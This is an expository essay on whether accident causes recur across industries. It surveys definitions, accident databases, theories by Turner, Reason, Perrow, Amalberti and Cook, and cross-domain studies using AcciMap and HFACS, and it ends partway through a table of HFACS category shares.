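# Whether accident causes recur across domains, and what safety analysis based on accident data can assess

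## What counts as a cause, and as the same cause

Accident analysis studies how accidents happened, usually to prevent more of them. Airlines, railways, shipping companies, chemical plants and hospitals all keep records for this purpose. Much of safety engineering uses these records on the assumption that the causes of accidents recur. If pilots, train drivers and plant operators repeatedly get into trouble for the same reasons, engineers can list those reasons once and check each new design against the list. But if most accidents are one of a kind, the list mainly describes past accidents and is less useful for checking new designs.

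The assumption matters most for systems that are too new to have had accidents. Mbaye, Walsh and colleagues (2024), writing at NASA about new kinds of flight operation, note that designers have to consider most or all incident scenarios before service begins, but have very little data to work from because the operations are new. Irshad and Walsh (2024) argue in *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports* that human error arises from much the same mental processes whatever the machine, so reports from one domain (an industry or field of operation) may inform the hazard assessment of a novel system in another. In an ASME interview, *Lessons from the Past*, Irshad says that an analyst studying the errors of ground controllers in autonomous aviation could draw on autonomous surface vehicles, which have produced far more operating data, as long as the analyst first puts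 the findings in context.

Other papers also apply findings from past accidents to a new technology, with less comment. *Analysis of historical road accident data supporting autonomous vehicle control strategies* proposes to search past road accidents for common reasons and to prepare self-driving cars accordingly. DGITM's *Safety validation of automated road transport systems* (2022), a study from the French transport ministry, calls the analysis of accidents with conventional vehicles "useful, even unavoidable" for validating automated ones. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats organisational failings that researchers have found behind past disasters as hazards in AI development.

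### Accidents, incidents, hazards and causes

An accident is an unintended event that causes harm. An incident is an unintended event that could have caused harm, or that caused only minor harm. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced a public database of AI failures, illustrates the difference with a fire in a cockpit. A small fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns one of them while they are putting it out. The same fault may have started the fire in both cases, since the two terms are defined by an event's outcome and not its cause.

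Legal definitions sort events precisely but a little arbitrarily. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) counts an event in flight as an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, if the aircraft sustains certain kinds of structural damage, or if it goes missing. Damage confined to a single engine does not count. The regulation also defines an intermediate class, the serious incident, for events whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident.

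A hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident, whether or not it ever has. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines it as a situation or object with the potential to cause injury, damage, loss of material or a reduced ability to perform a function. Designers want a list of hazards, but accident records reveal a hazard only after it has led to a recorded event.

Causes are harder to define, because investigators have to decide what to call one. Aviation law is permissive: a cause is any action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident. Rail investigators in Europe work with finer terms, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/572* (2020) lays down:

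- A causal factor is one whose removal would, in all likelihood, have prevented the event.
- A contributing factor made the event likelier, sooner or worse, but the event would have happened without it.
- A systemic factor is a causal or contributing factor of an organisational, managerial, societal or regulatory kind that is "likely to affect similar and related occurrences in the future".

The term "contributory factor" covers all of these. It means a condition or action that an analyst judges to have helped bring about an accident. It is better than "root cause", which suggests that each accident has a single origin and that the analyst has found it.

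The definition of a systemic factor includes the expectation that it will recur, so an investigator who classifies a factor as systemic is predicting that it will. That prediction may rest on a single accident, because the prescribed report structure asks for earlier events of a similar character only "if available". Counts of systemic factors across rail reports therefore partly reflect what investigators expected to recur.

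Exposure is the amount of activity, in miles, flights or hours, over which accidents are counted. Ten derailments in a million train-miles is a thousand times the rate of ten in a billion, but a list of derailments doesn't show the difference.

### What an accident database holds

An accident database is an organised collection of records of accidents, incidents or both. Government investigation boards compile some of the best known. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), for example, has records from 1962 onwards of all civil aviation accidents in its remit and selected incidents. Regulators and companies compile others. In the European Union's aviation reporting system, airlines and other organisations store and analyse mandatory and voluntary reports from their staff, and send the results to a national authority if they indicate a risk. The national authorities then contribute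 to a shared European Central Repository. Everyone uses compatible software and a common taxonomy, so an analyst can search across countries.

Voluntary schemes, by contrast, depend on people willing to describe their own mistakes. Paradis, Kazman and colleagues describe the best-known American scheme in *Augmenting Topic Finding in the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Pilots, air traffic controllers and flight attendants send in confidential reports. Expert analysts remove identifying details, assign codes, write a short synopsis and place the result in an online database.

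A typical record is mostly administrative. The coding guidance for ECCAIRS (2022), the software in which EU member states store their aviation reports, lists the fields every record must contain, including a headline, a file number, the responsible authority, the date, the place, the class and category of the event, and a free-text narrative. None of the common mandatory fields is called "cause". Reporters and investigators record their beliefs about causes largely in the narrative, which someone then has to read and interpret.

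Other databases do have cause fields, but they are often empty. Irshad and Walsh downloaded 6,501 NTSB aviation reports on events since January 2020 and found that only 3,826 had any text under "Probable Cause"; about 41 percent were blank. The European rail database, ERAIL, has one field for the direct cause and another for underlying causes. Irshad and Walsh kept 2,852 of its 3,707 reports after dropping those with neither field filled in and those with no English text.

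Public databases may also be less informative than private ones. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) reports this tendency even in industries where regulation requires an analysis of causes, and adds that the records sometimes separate technologies so unclearly that causes can't be classified at all. The problem is worse for AI. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on press coverage, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that most of its entries lack the official investigation reports that transport accidents generate. Sparse records probably bias the search for recurring causes toward finding them, because an analyst who can't see which component failed, or why, can still write "inadequate testing", which will match many other records.

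Most incidents these systems collect are minor. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) cites over 2 million safety incidents reported each year in the English National Health Service, of which around 50,000, or about one in forty, caused moderate to severe harm or death.

### The same cause, at three levels of description

Two accidents have the same cause only under some description of the cause. An invented pair makes this concrete.

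A commuter train approaches a junction outside a station. A warning sounds in the cab, as it does at every signal that is not green. The driver presses a button to acknowledge it, which he does perhaps a hundred times a shift, but he does not brake. The train passes a red signal and strikes another train crossing the junction. Four drivers had passed the same signal at red in the previous three years. Managers had retrained each of them, postponed a review of the signal's position, and tightened the timetable.

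On a coastal freighter at night, an alarm indicates high water in the bottom of the engine room. A faulty float switch has already set it off about twenty times that month, so the engineer on watch silences it without going to look. This time a corroded pipe is letting in seawater, and the ship loses power and runs aground. The crew had reported the false alarms, but the company had put off repairing the switch until the next docking. It had also cut the engine-room watch from two people to one.

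| Level of description | Train | Ship | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical event | A train enters an occupied junction | Seawater enters through a corroded pipe | Nothing |
| Human or technical mechanism | The driver acknowledges a warning by habit | The engineer silences an alarm by habit | A habitual response to a warning |
| Organisational condition | Earlier reports without effective action, a postponed review, a tighter timetable | Earlier reports without action, a postponed repair, a smaller crew | Nearly everything |

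Whether these accidents had the same cause therefore depends on the level of description, meaning how specifically the cause is described. At the level of physical events, a railway engineer would learn nothing about junctions from shipping accidents. At the organisational level, the two reports reach almost the same conclusions.

The match in the middle row is more fragile than it appears in the table. Both people had stopped reacting to a sound, but for different reasons: the driver's warnings were correct but mostly called for no immediate braking, while the engineer's were false. A rule to eliminate false alarms would have saved the ship but not helped the train. If the mechanism is described slightly more specifically, as "habituation to false alarms", the two accidents no longer share it.

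Broad descriptions recur more but give a designer less to work with. The railway learns from the physical account to fit equipment that brakes a train automatically at a red signal, and the shipowner learns to replace a pipe. Neither they nor any other designer can learn which component to change from "managers did not act on earlier reports". Information theory offers a rough measure of this loss. If a factor appears in a share *p* of all accidents, finding it in a particular accident yields −log₂ *p* bits of information about which kind of accident it was. That is about 5.6 bits for a factor present in 2 of 100 accidents, and about 0.15 bits for one present in 90 of 100.

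Organisational factors are close to that second figure. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) write that they play a role in almost all accidents. That may well be right, and such factors would then deserve a manager's or regulator's attention, since a company can change how it handles reports. But it would also make agreement between accident reports at this level unsurprising. Postponed repairs and tight schedules are also common in organisations that have had no accident, and only a comparison group of uneventful operations could show whether they are more common where accidents happen.

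### Five lost spacecraft

A real set of cases shows the same pattern, along with something more useful. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, compared five losses between 1996 and the end of the decade. Each had its own technical story:

- The Ariane 5 launcher broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight after its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, shut down.
- The Mars Climate Orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere too low because a ground software file gave thruster data in English units where the trajectory models needed metric ones.
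- The Mars Polar Lander most likely cut its engines 40 metres up, when software took a spurious signal from the unfolding legs for touchdown.
- A Titan rocket left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong constant for a filter.
- Controllers lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO for four months after a series of errors in changing and running ground procedures.

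Leveson found "striking similarities" behind these events: complacency about software, responsibility divided so that nobody held all of it, poor flow of information, and weak reviews and testing. Complacency appeared in all five, and she calls it the root of most of the other factors. An engineer on a sixth spacecraft would find this hard to act on, because the advice "Do not be complacent" does not identify a unit error or a bad filter constant. The orbiter's team also had reasons for its confidence that looked good at the time, since its laboratory's interplanetary navigation had worked well for thirty years.

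A narrower match in her descriptions deserves more attention than the broad one. The Ariane 5 software that failed included a function that the new launcher did not need after takeoff, which the engineers had left in for "commonality" with Ariane 4. The Titan's roll rate filter was also unnecessary, and the engineers had left it in for "consistency". Two of the five losses thus involved code that served no purpose on that flight and had been kept for uniformity. This description is broad enough to fit unrelated rockets but specific enough to act on, because designers can look for functions the mission does not need and remove or justify them. Accident knowledge will probably have to be about this specific to help designers of other systems.

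The comparison calls for caution, first because Leveson chose accidents that involved software, so software was bound to be important in her findings. Second, several of the official reports blamed the software without examining how its developers came to make the error, so she had to look for that information elsewhere.

Investigators often decide beforehand at what level to describe causes by adopting a classification scheme, a fixed list of factor types into which they sort their findings. One such scheme is HFACS, a four-level list of human and organisational factors first made for military aviation. AcciMap serves a similar purpose without a fixed list, using a diagram that places factors on levels from government down to equipment. Both make reports easier to compare, but they can also make accidents look more alike than a free description would.

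### Three separate claims about recurrence

"Accident causes recur" can mean at least three things, and writers on safety often slide from one to another.

The most modest claim is that causes recur within a domain, so that the next airliner crash will resemble earlier ones. The five spacecraft accidents Leveson studied support this claim at the organisational level and, in the case of the unneeded code, somewhat below it, but they are not evidence about ferries. Causes recur within a domain because the equipment, training and regulations are largely the same from one accident to the next.

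That explanation is weaker for the claim that causes recur across domains, which Irshad and Walsh rely on when they offer rail reports to the designers of new aircraft. They point to human cognition instead. With AI, even the boundary of a domain is hard to draw. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* observes that aviation accidents share a well-defined operating context, while people can use intelligent systems in any context. If the same kind of software fails in a hospital and on a road, the two failures might count as belonging to one domain or two.

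The remaining claim, known as the common cause hypothesis, is that minor incidents and serious accidents have the same causes. Word choice can imply this without stating it. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes incidents as "precursors or near-misses", and a precursor by definition leads to something worse. The preamble to the EU's aviation reporting regulation is more careful, stating that accidents are "often preceded" by incidents that reveal hazards. That could be true even if most incidents never lead to an accident and have different causes.

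Any of the three claims can hold without the others. In the invented rail accident, four drivers had passed the same signal harmlessly before the fifth hit a train, so minor and serious events at one signal on one railway shared a cause. Shipping and rail disasters might have the same causes, even if none of those causes produce the bruises and sprained ankles in either industry. Practical methods tend to need more than one of the claims. A manufacturer that reads airline near-miss reports to learn how its delivery drones might kill someone assumes that causes carry over from airliners to drones and that near misses have the same causes as deaths.

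## Theoretical arguments for and against recurring causes

Arguments for and against recurring causes come mostly from theories of how accidents happen. Sociologists, psychologists and physicians developed the main theories between the 1970s and about 2001, often by reading inquiries into disasters. The two sides disagree less than their reputations suggest, because they often describe causes at different levels.

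### Disasters that build up unnoticed

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, wrote the earliest of these theories. He studied the public inquiries into three major disasters for a 1976 paper and extended the work in his 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*. The retrospective *Barry Turner*, which reprints his key passages, includes his list of features common to all three disasters: rigid beliefs inside the institution, a smaller problem that distracted people from the larger one, complaints from outsiders that nobody followed up, trouble handling information, strangers who made the danger worse, breaches of regulations, and playing down danger as it grew.

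Turner thought these features accumulated over years, in what he called an incubation period, the second of his six stages. In the first stage, people hold accepted beliefs about hazards and take precautions to match. During incubation, events contradict those beliefs, but people miss or misread them. Then a precipitating event shows that the beliefs were wrong, the disaster begins, rescuers improvise, and the institution revises its beliefs and rules.

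The loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people, fits this sequence well. Ross (2010) summarises the inquiry for railway managers in *Challenges in sustaining rail safety*. The dangerous design came about in three steps: the original fuel system, a conditioning pack added later, and then equipment for refuelling in the air. The people who prepared the aircraft's safety case assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The inquiry listed seven earlier incidents as warnings, five of them on Nimrods, and found that the organisation had mostly treated them as one-offs.

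Turner argues that accident causes recur. He reasons that a disaster needs time and the resources of a large organisation, so one person's error or a run of bad luck is rarely enough to cause one, and that organisations overlook contrary evidence in a few characteristic ways. Disasters should therefore incubate similarly in every industry, and in 1994 he wrote that the pattern "recurs in many disasters and in many industries".

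The first premise limits the conclusion to disasters. Turner said that the last mistake may fully explain an ordinary accident but is relatively unimportant in a disaster. Most records in an accident database describe small events, to which his theory may not apply.

The second premise has weaker support, because Turner read only about organisations that had failed and so had no comparison group. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, later made the same objection to accident investigations in general. Perrow also reviewed a book based largely on Turner's work, and complained that its general scheme made everything equally important. The complaint is fair, because nearly any large organisation would score several points on the list.

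### Likeness between organisations

Brian Toft and Simon Reynolds developed Turner's work into something closer to advice. Toft (1992), in *The Failure of Hindsight*, had found it disturbing that people often knew the cause of a disaster beforehand and did little about it. If so, organisations need to know whose accidents they should be learning from. Toft and Reynolds (2005), in *General organisational learning*, answer partly with the idea of isomorphism, a likeness in structure that exposes two organisations to the same failure. Their book distinguishes four kinds:

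- Event isomorphism, where different events create the same hazardous situation. A driver who passes a red signal and a wiring fault that turns the signal green can both put two trains on one stretch of track.
- Cross-organisational isomorphism, between separately owned organisations in the same industry, such as two airlines.
- Common-mode isomorphism, between organisations in different industries that use the same component, material or procedure.
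- Self-isomorphism, between units of one large organisation that do the same work, such as the branches of a bank.

The reasoning is that if one organisation had an accident, another that resembles it in the respect that mattered is exposed to the same accident. This is valid, but the resemblance is hard to establish. Nobody knows which respects mattered until someone has explained the accident, and any two large organisations are alike in some way.

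Common-mode isomorphism is the most useful kind for learning across domains, because an engineer can check for it in advance. Polyurethane foam burns fast and gives off toxic smoke in a cinema just as it does in a furniture shop, so a cinema owner can learn from a shop fire by checking whether the cinema's seats contain the foam. Similarities in management are much harder to check. Helen Rycraft, of the British nuclear company Magnox, cites BP's Texas City and Macondo accidents as well-known examples of repeat accidents. Texas City was a refinery explosion and Macondo was a blowout at an offshore well, so the repeated cause was probably in how BP was run, and a list of failed equipment would not include it.

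### Latent conditions and the Swiss cheese model

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone working directly on the system, such as a pilot or a nurse. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or writers of procedures built into the system, perhaps years earlier. Even sensible decisions can create latent conditions. *An organisation with a memory*, a report on learning from failure in Britain's National Health Service, gives the example of a budget that leaves some departments with less money than others, and so with tired or inexperienced staff.

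In Reason's Swiss cheese model, each defence against harm is a slice of cheese with holes in it. Active failures and latent conditions cause the holes, which open, close and move. An accident happens when holes in every slice briefly line up.

The same report describes the death of a boy in 1997 who was due to receive two cancer drugs, vincristine into a vein and methotrexate into his spine. No bed was free on the cancer ward, so the hospital put him on a general one. He had eaten before his anaesthetic, so staff moved the procedure from morning to afternoon. The doctor who was to give the spinal injection had booked the afternoon off and assumed a colleague would take over, but there was no formal handover. A housekeeper brought both drugs to the ward together, against a hospital rule the ward staff had never heard of, and said both should go to the operating theatre. The cancer specialist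 could not leave his own ward and told the anaesthetist to go ahead, unaware that both drugs were there. The anaesthetist, who had never given chemotherapy, injected the vincristine into the boy's spine, which is almost always fatal.

Reason argues that organisations can learn from such events because latent conditions exist before an accident and contribute to many different accidents. Nobody can predict the exact form of an active failure, but an organisation that finds and removes latent conditions can prevent accidents unlike any it has had.

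The boy's death supports much of this. Nobody could have foreseen that a meal and a doctor's afternoon off would combine to cause it, but an inspector could have discovered beforehand that staff on general wards didn't know the rule about separating the drugs. The case gives less support to recurrence across industries, because its causes apply to any workplace only when they are described as generally as "staff do not know a safety rule". Details such as vincristine and methotrexate travelling together are specific to hospitals.

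The number of defences also varies between domains. Airliners and nuclear plants have many layers, but in surgery little except the surgeon's skill protects a nerve from the scalpel, so the same latent condition is likely to do more damage in a hospital. The health service report accordingly says that transfer from other sectors is often possible but "cannot be assumed". Some of Reason's successors have been more confident about transfer. HFACS and Tripod both grew out of his model, and Tripod uses one fixed list of failure types for every industry.

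### One kind of mind in every industry

Irshad and Walsh base their case for using accident reports across domains on psychology. People everywhere have the same limits of attention and memory, which lead to characteristic errors, such as skipping a step after an interruption or settling on the first explanation that comes to mind. Operators in every industry should therefore make the same kinds of error.

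The first premise is hard to dispute, but whether a human limit leads to an error depends on the surroundings. *An organisation with a memory* states that inquiries more often point to error-prone situations than to error-prone people. For example, a word processor that asks before closing an unsaved file makes forgetting to save harmless without improving the user's memory.

The Kegworth air crash of 1989 shows how much errors depend on their surroundings. One engine of a Boeing 737 failed, the crew shut down the other by mistake, and 47 people died. The aircraft's warning system had not clearly shown the pilots what had happened, and by their account air traffic control kept interrupting them as they reconsidered. A plant operator might settle on a wrong diagnosis in the same way, but preventing it requires knowing which displays and interruptions made the mistake likely, and at Kegworth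 those were particular to a cockpit. So the kinds of error probably carry over between industries better than their frequencies or remedies do.

The argument also applies only to causes that act through a human operator. The engine at Kegworth failed because its fan blades fractured, which human attention does not explain. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the Mars Polar Lander's legs, engines and software all did what their specifications required, and that the loss came from an interaction the designers had not accounted for. Extending the argument to designers, who also have human minds, makes it too vague to help with a particular machine, because a designer's oversight can produce almost any kind of defect. The argument is therefore much less useful for systems without an operator than for crewed ones.

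### Perrow's normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow developed the best-known case against recurrence. He identified two properties of risky systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. A tightly coupled system has so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

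Small failures happen in every system. Where interactions are complex, two or more of them will sometimes combine in a way nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, operators will have no time to work out what is happening. Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will have accidents however good their staff and safety devices are. He called these accidents "normal", meaning inevitable. Extra safety devices can increase the risk by adding complexity. The space shuttle Challenger had a backup for the seal that failed in 1986, but the first seal's failure led the second to fail too. Confidence in the backup had also helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

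Perrow described only some accidents as new combinations, which a catalogue of past sequences wouldn't contain. In the passages that *Barry Turner* reprints, he says that most accidents in the risky systems he studied came from a major failure that someone could have prevented, and only "a substantial minority" from unexpected interactions. He later wrote that the vast majority of disasters would have organisational and ultimately sociocultural causes, which is close to Turner's view. So even if Perrow is right, most accidents could still have causes worth cataloguing.

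Perrow's theory also predicts accident rates poorly. Leveson and colleagues reason that, if it were right, industries with complex interactions and tight coupling should have more accidents. But commercial aviation has very few, and nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon by accident in more than 60 years. Mining, which Perrow rated relatively low on his chart, has always been dangerous. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants, as part of manufacturing, as evidence against the theory, but this seems unfair because Perrow put chemical plants on his own list of high-risk technologies.

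Perrow could reply that he was predicting a type of accident, not the total number. Testing that would require measuring complexity and coupling without looking at the accidents first. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred both properties from a rough idea of how often each kind of system had accidents.

Leveson and colleagues would rate the complexity and coupling of individual designs instead of whole industries. Spacecraft designers, for example, favour loosely coupled designs, although Perrow put space missions in his complex and tightly coupled group. If complexity and coupling are properties of designs, the most informative systems to compare with a new one may be in another industry, and an analyst would have to look at how each system works to find them.

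### The reply from high-reliability research

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other American researchers answered Perrow by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. In their view, these organisations use the kind of complex, tightly coupled technology that worried Perrow, but their staff look hard for small failures, distrust simple explanations and let front-line experts make decisions in a crisis. Because accidents are rare there despite the technology, the researchers concluded that other organisations could avoid system accidents by adopting these habits. Their argument also relies on causes recurring across organisations, in this case the causes of safety.

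Leveson and colleagues doubt that these organisations are counterexamples to Perrow. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and hand them over between separate sectors, so there is time to notice one person's mistake, which in engineering terms is loose coupling. The choice of cases is also a problem, because Turner had read only about failures and the high-reliability researchers picked organisations for their good records. Neither could therefore tell which features distinguish safe organisations from unsafe ones.

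These organisations had favourable conditions that may not exist elsewhere. Their technology changed slowly, and their staff understood it almost completely. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when officers could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences.

The effect of a safety practice can depend heavily on its setting. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, and this is nearly always safe because the surrounding airspace is almost empty. At a busy airport, the same authority reduces one hazard but increases another, since pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

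The dispute between Perrow and these researchers has never had a clear test. A plane crash looks like evidence for Perrow, and a long decline in crashes looks like evidence for his critics, but neither side has said what would count against its own theory.

### Very safe systems and changing failures

René Amalberti, a French physician who studied aviation safety, argued in a 2001 paper that past events stop predicting the next accident once a system becomes extremely safe, with about one disaster in ten million events. Engineers remove recurring causes as a system improves, so the remaining accidents come from combinations of minor factors, none of which would cause even a serious incident alone. Crews routinely encounter these factors without harm, so reports about them give little warning of a fatal combination.

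This argument depends on causes having recurred in the past, since engineers could only have removed recurring causes if there were some. It is therefore strongest against accident catalogues in mature, very safe industries, and barely applies to industries that still have the same accidents every month. It also does not hold for every accident in a very safe industry, because new parts can fail repeatedly. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after the same flight-control software, which was new to the aircraft, reacted to false sensor readings.

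Richard Cook (1998), a physician at the University of Chicago, extended the doubt to latent conditions. In *How Complex Systems Fail* he argues that complex systems always run with several flaws, each too small to cause a catastrophe alone. The flaws keep changing because technology and working arrangements change, and because efforts to remove flaws introduce new ones. If so, a list of flaws from past accidents goes steadily out of date.

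Cook and Reason disagree about removing latent conditions before an accident. Reason thought organisations could find and remove them. Cook says this is expensive, and that it is hard to see in advance how a particular flaw might contribute. In the hospital where the boy died, an inspector might have noticed that ward staff didn't know the drug rule, along with a hundred other shortcomings, and had no obvious reason to deal with that one first. But Cook doesn't say how fast flaws change, and some change very slowly. A coroner's inquiry concluded that the Nimrod had never been airworthy in the nearly 40 years since it entered service.

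### Combinations and their ingredients

| Theorist | Expected to repeat | Not expected to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Turner | Long incubation with missed or misread warnings | The final error |
| Reason | Latent conditions, such as understaffing | The exact form of an active failure |
| Perrow | Interactive complexity together with tight coupling | The particular interaction of small failures |
| Amalberti | Minor factors in everyday operation | The combination that causes a disaster |
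| Cook | The presence of several small flaws | Which flaws they are |

None of these writers expects whole sequences of events to repeat. Perrow rejects the idea most firmly, yet he explained accidents in nuclear plants, tankers, aircraft and chemical works by the same two structural conditions. He therefore believes as much as Turner does that causes recur across industries when they are described at this structural level.

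In *Towards a unified model of accident causation*, Salmon, Hulme and colleagues (2022) questioned experts over three rounds about 15 general features of complex systems that contribute to both safety and accidents. The experts settled on 14, and thought 10 important enough for a single model of all accidents. Agreement is easy to reach on features this general. The consensus is evidence about what specialists believe, and confirming it would require comparing actual accidents.

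The useful disagreement is about mid-level causes, such as the unneeded code in two of the five lost spacecraft. Suppose, for illustration, that an industry has 50 equally common latent conditions, and an accident happens whenever three of them coincide. There are 19,600 possible combinations, so among 100 accidents the expected number of pairs with the same combination is about 0.25. Comparing whole accidents will therefore probably reveal no repeats, but counting individual conditions will reveal many, because each condition appears in six accidents on average.

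Suppose Cook is right that the conditions change, and half of the 50 have been replaced by new ones. The next accident then has about a 12 percent chance of involving only conditions from the old list, so the list is a poor guide to what the accident will look like. But it has about an 88 percent chance of involving at least one condition from the list. Cook holds that each small failure is necessary for the catastrophe. If so, removing that one condition would have prevented the accident. His argument therefore weakens the case for using a catalogue to predict accidents much more than the case for using it to prevent them.

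Real conditions are neither equally common nor independent, and removing even 25 of them could be costly and could create new conditions. The result also depends on defining the conditions narrowly, because if the 50 were merged into five broad headings, nearly every accident would match the list.

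## Comparisons of accidents across industries

Several research groups have tried to count the conditions that recur in accidents across industries. Mining and airline reports describe events in different words, so the researchers first have to put them into common terms. Most have used AcciMap or HFACS, and each method makes some kinds of recurrence easier to find than others.

### One silenced alarm, coded twice

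In the invented freighter accident, an engineer silenced a high-water alarm after about twenty false alarms that month. That action is enough to illustrate both methods.

AcciMap comes from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. From top to bottom, its usual six levels are government; regulators and associations; company management and local government; technical and operational management; physical processes and people's actions; and equipment and surroundings. An analyst who followed the procedure in HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, a guide for the oil and gas industry, would treat the freighter roughly like this:

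1. The analyst reads the evidence and puts the immediate causes in the bottom rows. "Engineer silences alarm without looking" goes with people's actions, and "corroded pipe lets in water" goes with equipment.
2. The analyst asks how each cause came about, or why nothing prevented it, and places the answers higher up. The postponed switch repair belongs to technical and operational management. The cut in the watch from two people to one belongs to company management.
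3. The analyst draws arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from A to B is correct if B would probably not have happened without A, and if nothing else needs to go between them. The postponed repair passes the first test, since an engineer who had heard no false alarms would probably have gone to look. It fails the second, so the analyst inserts "about twenty false alarms in a month" between the two.
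4. The analyst extends every chain upwards at least as far as the organisation, merges similar causes into more general ones, and checks the logic of the whole diagram.

Because the last step requires every chain to reach the organisational level, every finished AcciMap will contain organisational factors, whatever the accident. Merging similar causes also makes the descriptions broader. This advice is sensible for a company that wants to learn from one accident, but it makes organisational factors across a set of AcciMaps only weak evidence that the accidents had much in common.

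HFACS works from a fixed list. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann drew it up with 17 categories, and later versions have 19, on four levels:

- Unsafe acts: skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors and violations of rules.
- Preconditions for unsafe acts: the physical and technological environment, the operator's mental and physical state, teamwork and fitness for duty.
- Unsafe supervision: inadequate supervision, badly planned operations, failure to correct a known problem, and violations by supervisors.
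- Organisational influences: management of resources, organisational climate and organisational processes.

The analyst lists each failing in the accident report, assigns it to a level and then to a category on that level, and marks the category as present in that accident. After doing this for many accidents, the analyst can calculate the percentage in which each category appeared.

The engineer's action is clearly an unsafe act, but its category depends on why he silenced the alarm. It is a skill-based error if he pressed the button out of habit, a decision error if he considered the alarm and judged it false, and a violation if the ship's rules required him to check. In the invented story, he acted out of habit. A real report might record only that he silenced the alarm and did not investigate, which would fit all three categories. Analysts may well choose different categories in such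 cases, and Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017) tested an AcciMap scheme for the same problem in *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*.

An AcciMap shows one accident in detail, while HFACS produces a row of yes-or-no entries that is easy to add up across accidents. Researchers have used HFACS more often than AcciMap. In *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues reviewed 73 articles published between 1990 and mid-2018, of which 43 used HFACS and 20 used AcciMap. The other ten used two newer methods, one of which looks for failures of control and the other for unlucky combinations of normal variation.

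### Merging AcciMaps

*The big picture on accident causation* (2020), by Salmon, Hulme and colleagues, is the largest merger of AcciMaps. They extracted 5,587 contributory factors and the links between them from 23 published analyses, grouped similar factors by theme into 79 types, and combined the results into one AcciMap covering many accidents and several domains. They concluded that a set of generic factors consistently plays a role in major accidents regardless of domain. They also found that kinds of factor usually associated with front-line operators are common at several levels of the system.

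*Something for everyone* (Salmon, Hulme and colleagues, 2020) derives its 79 types from the same accidents in which it then finds them. It offers the types as a scheme that analysts can apply in any domain, partly so that others can pool accidents. A scheme designed to fit every domain will produce a good deal of recurrence by itself.

AcciMap studies in Hulme and colleagues' review identified 40 factors on average. If an analyst distributed 40 factors at random among 79 equally likely types, any given type would appear in about 40 percent of accidents, and would very probably appear in at least one of a dozen accidents. Real types are not equally likely, but when accidents have this many factors and every type is general enough to apply anywhere, it isn't surprising that a type appears in many industries. It would be more informative to know which types appear far more often than random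 assignment would produce, or never appear in some industries.

The total of 5,587 is also surprisingly high. The 20 AcciMap studies in Hulme and colleagues' review identified only about 800 factors, while the merged study has nearly seven times as many from 23 analyses. A few analyses probably covered many incidents, and the merged study probably counted a factor again for each incident in which it appeared. Seventeen of the 20 reviewed studies covered a single accident each, but one covered 1,014 incidents and another covered 226. Both of these larger studies examined led outdoor recreation, such as canoeing trips for school groups, and included near misses. If they account for most of the merged total, it reflects outdoor recreation more than industry.

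*Road Collision Investigation Project* (Stanton, 2022) applied the approach to British roads. Investigators in three police areas learned the AcciMap method and used it to analyse 37 collisions at eight levels, with national and international influences at the top. Stanton and his analysts sorted the resulting 1,656 factors into 19 types, such as "training", "culture" and "road conditions". Fourteen types matched or resembled those in the merged study or in an earlier study of truck crashes. The other five, which include vehicle design, protective equipment and drivers' past convictions, had no counterpart in either.

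Stanton treats the 14 matches as a partial validation of his scheme and concludes that a common network of factors lies behind most road collisions. The matches show that analysts can describe road collisions and other accidents in the same vocabulary. The evidence for a common network is weaker, because each collision had about 29 contributory factors on average, and 29 factors distributed at random among 19 types would put any given type in about 79 percent of collisions.

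He also reports that almost 60 percent of the factors were above the level of drivers, vehicles and roads. The factors include 593 protective ones, which reduced the harm or could have done so. Of the 1,063 factors that contributed to collisions, 51 percent were at the two lowest levels, which cover drivers, vehicles and roads, and the rest were at higher levels.

Stanton found that legislation and regulation had the most influence over the other factors in his network, and he recommends concentrating on such high-level factors. This result is probably partly due to how analysts draw the diagrams. HPOG's guide requires all arrows to point downwards, and a rule like that tends to make factors near the top look like influences on everything else. To find out whether a new law would prevent more collisions than a redesigned junction, analysts need evidence from places that have tried them.

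### Counting with HFACS

HFACS studies allow more direct comparisons, because they report the percentage of accidents in which each category was present. Hulme and colleagues pooled 22 of them, covering 4,456 accidents. For each category, they averaged the studies' percentages, weighting each study by its number of accidents. A study of 1,020 accidents thus counts about 25 times as much as a study of 41.

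| HFACS category | Level | Share of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based error | Unsafe act | 53.5% |
| Decision error | Unsafe act | 36.5% |
| Physical environment | Precondition | 30.6% |
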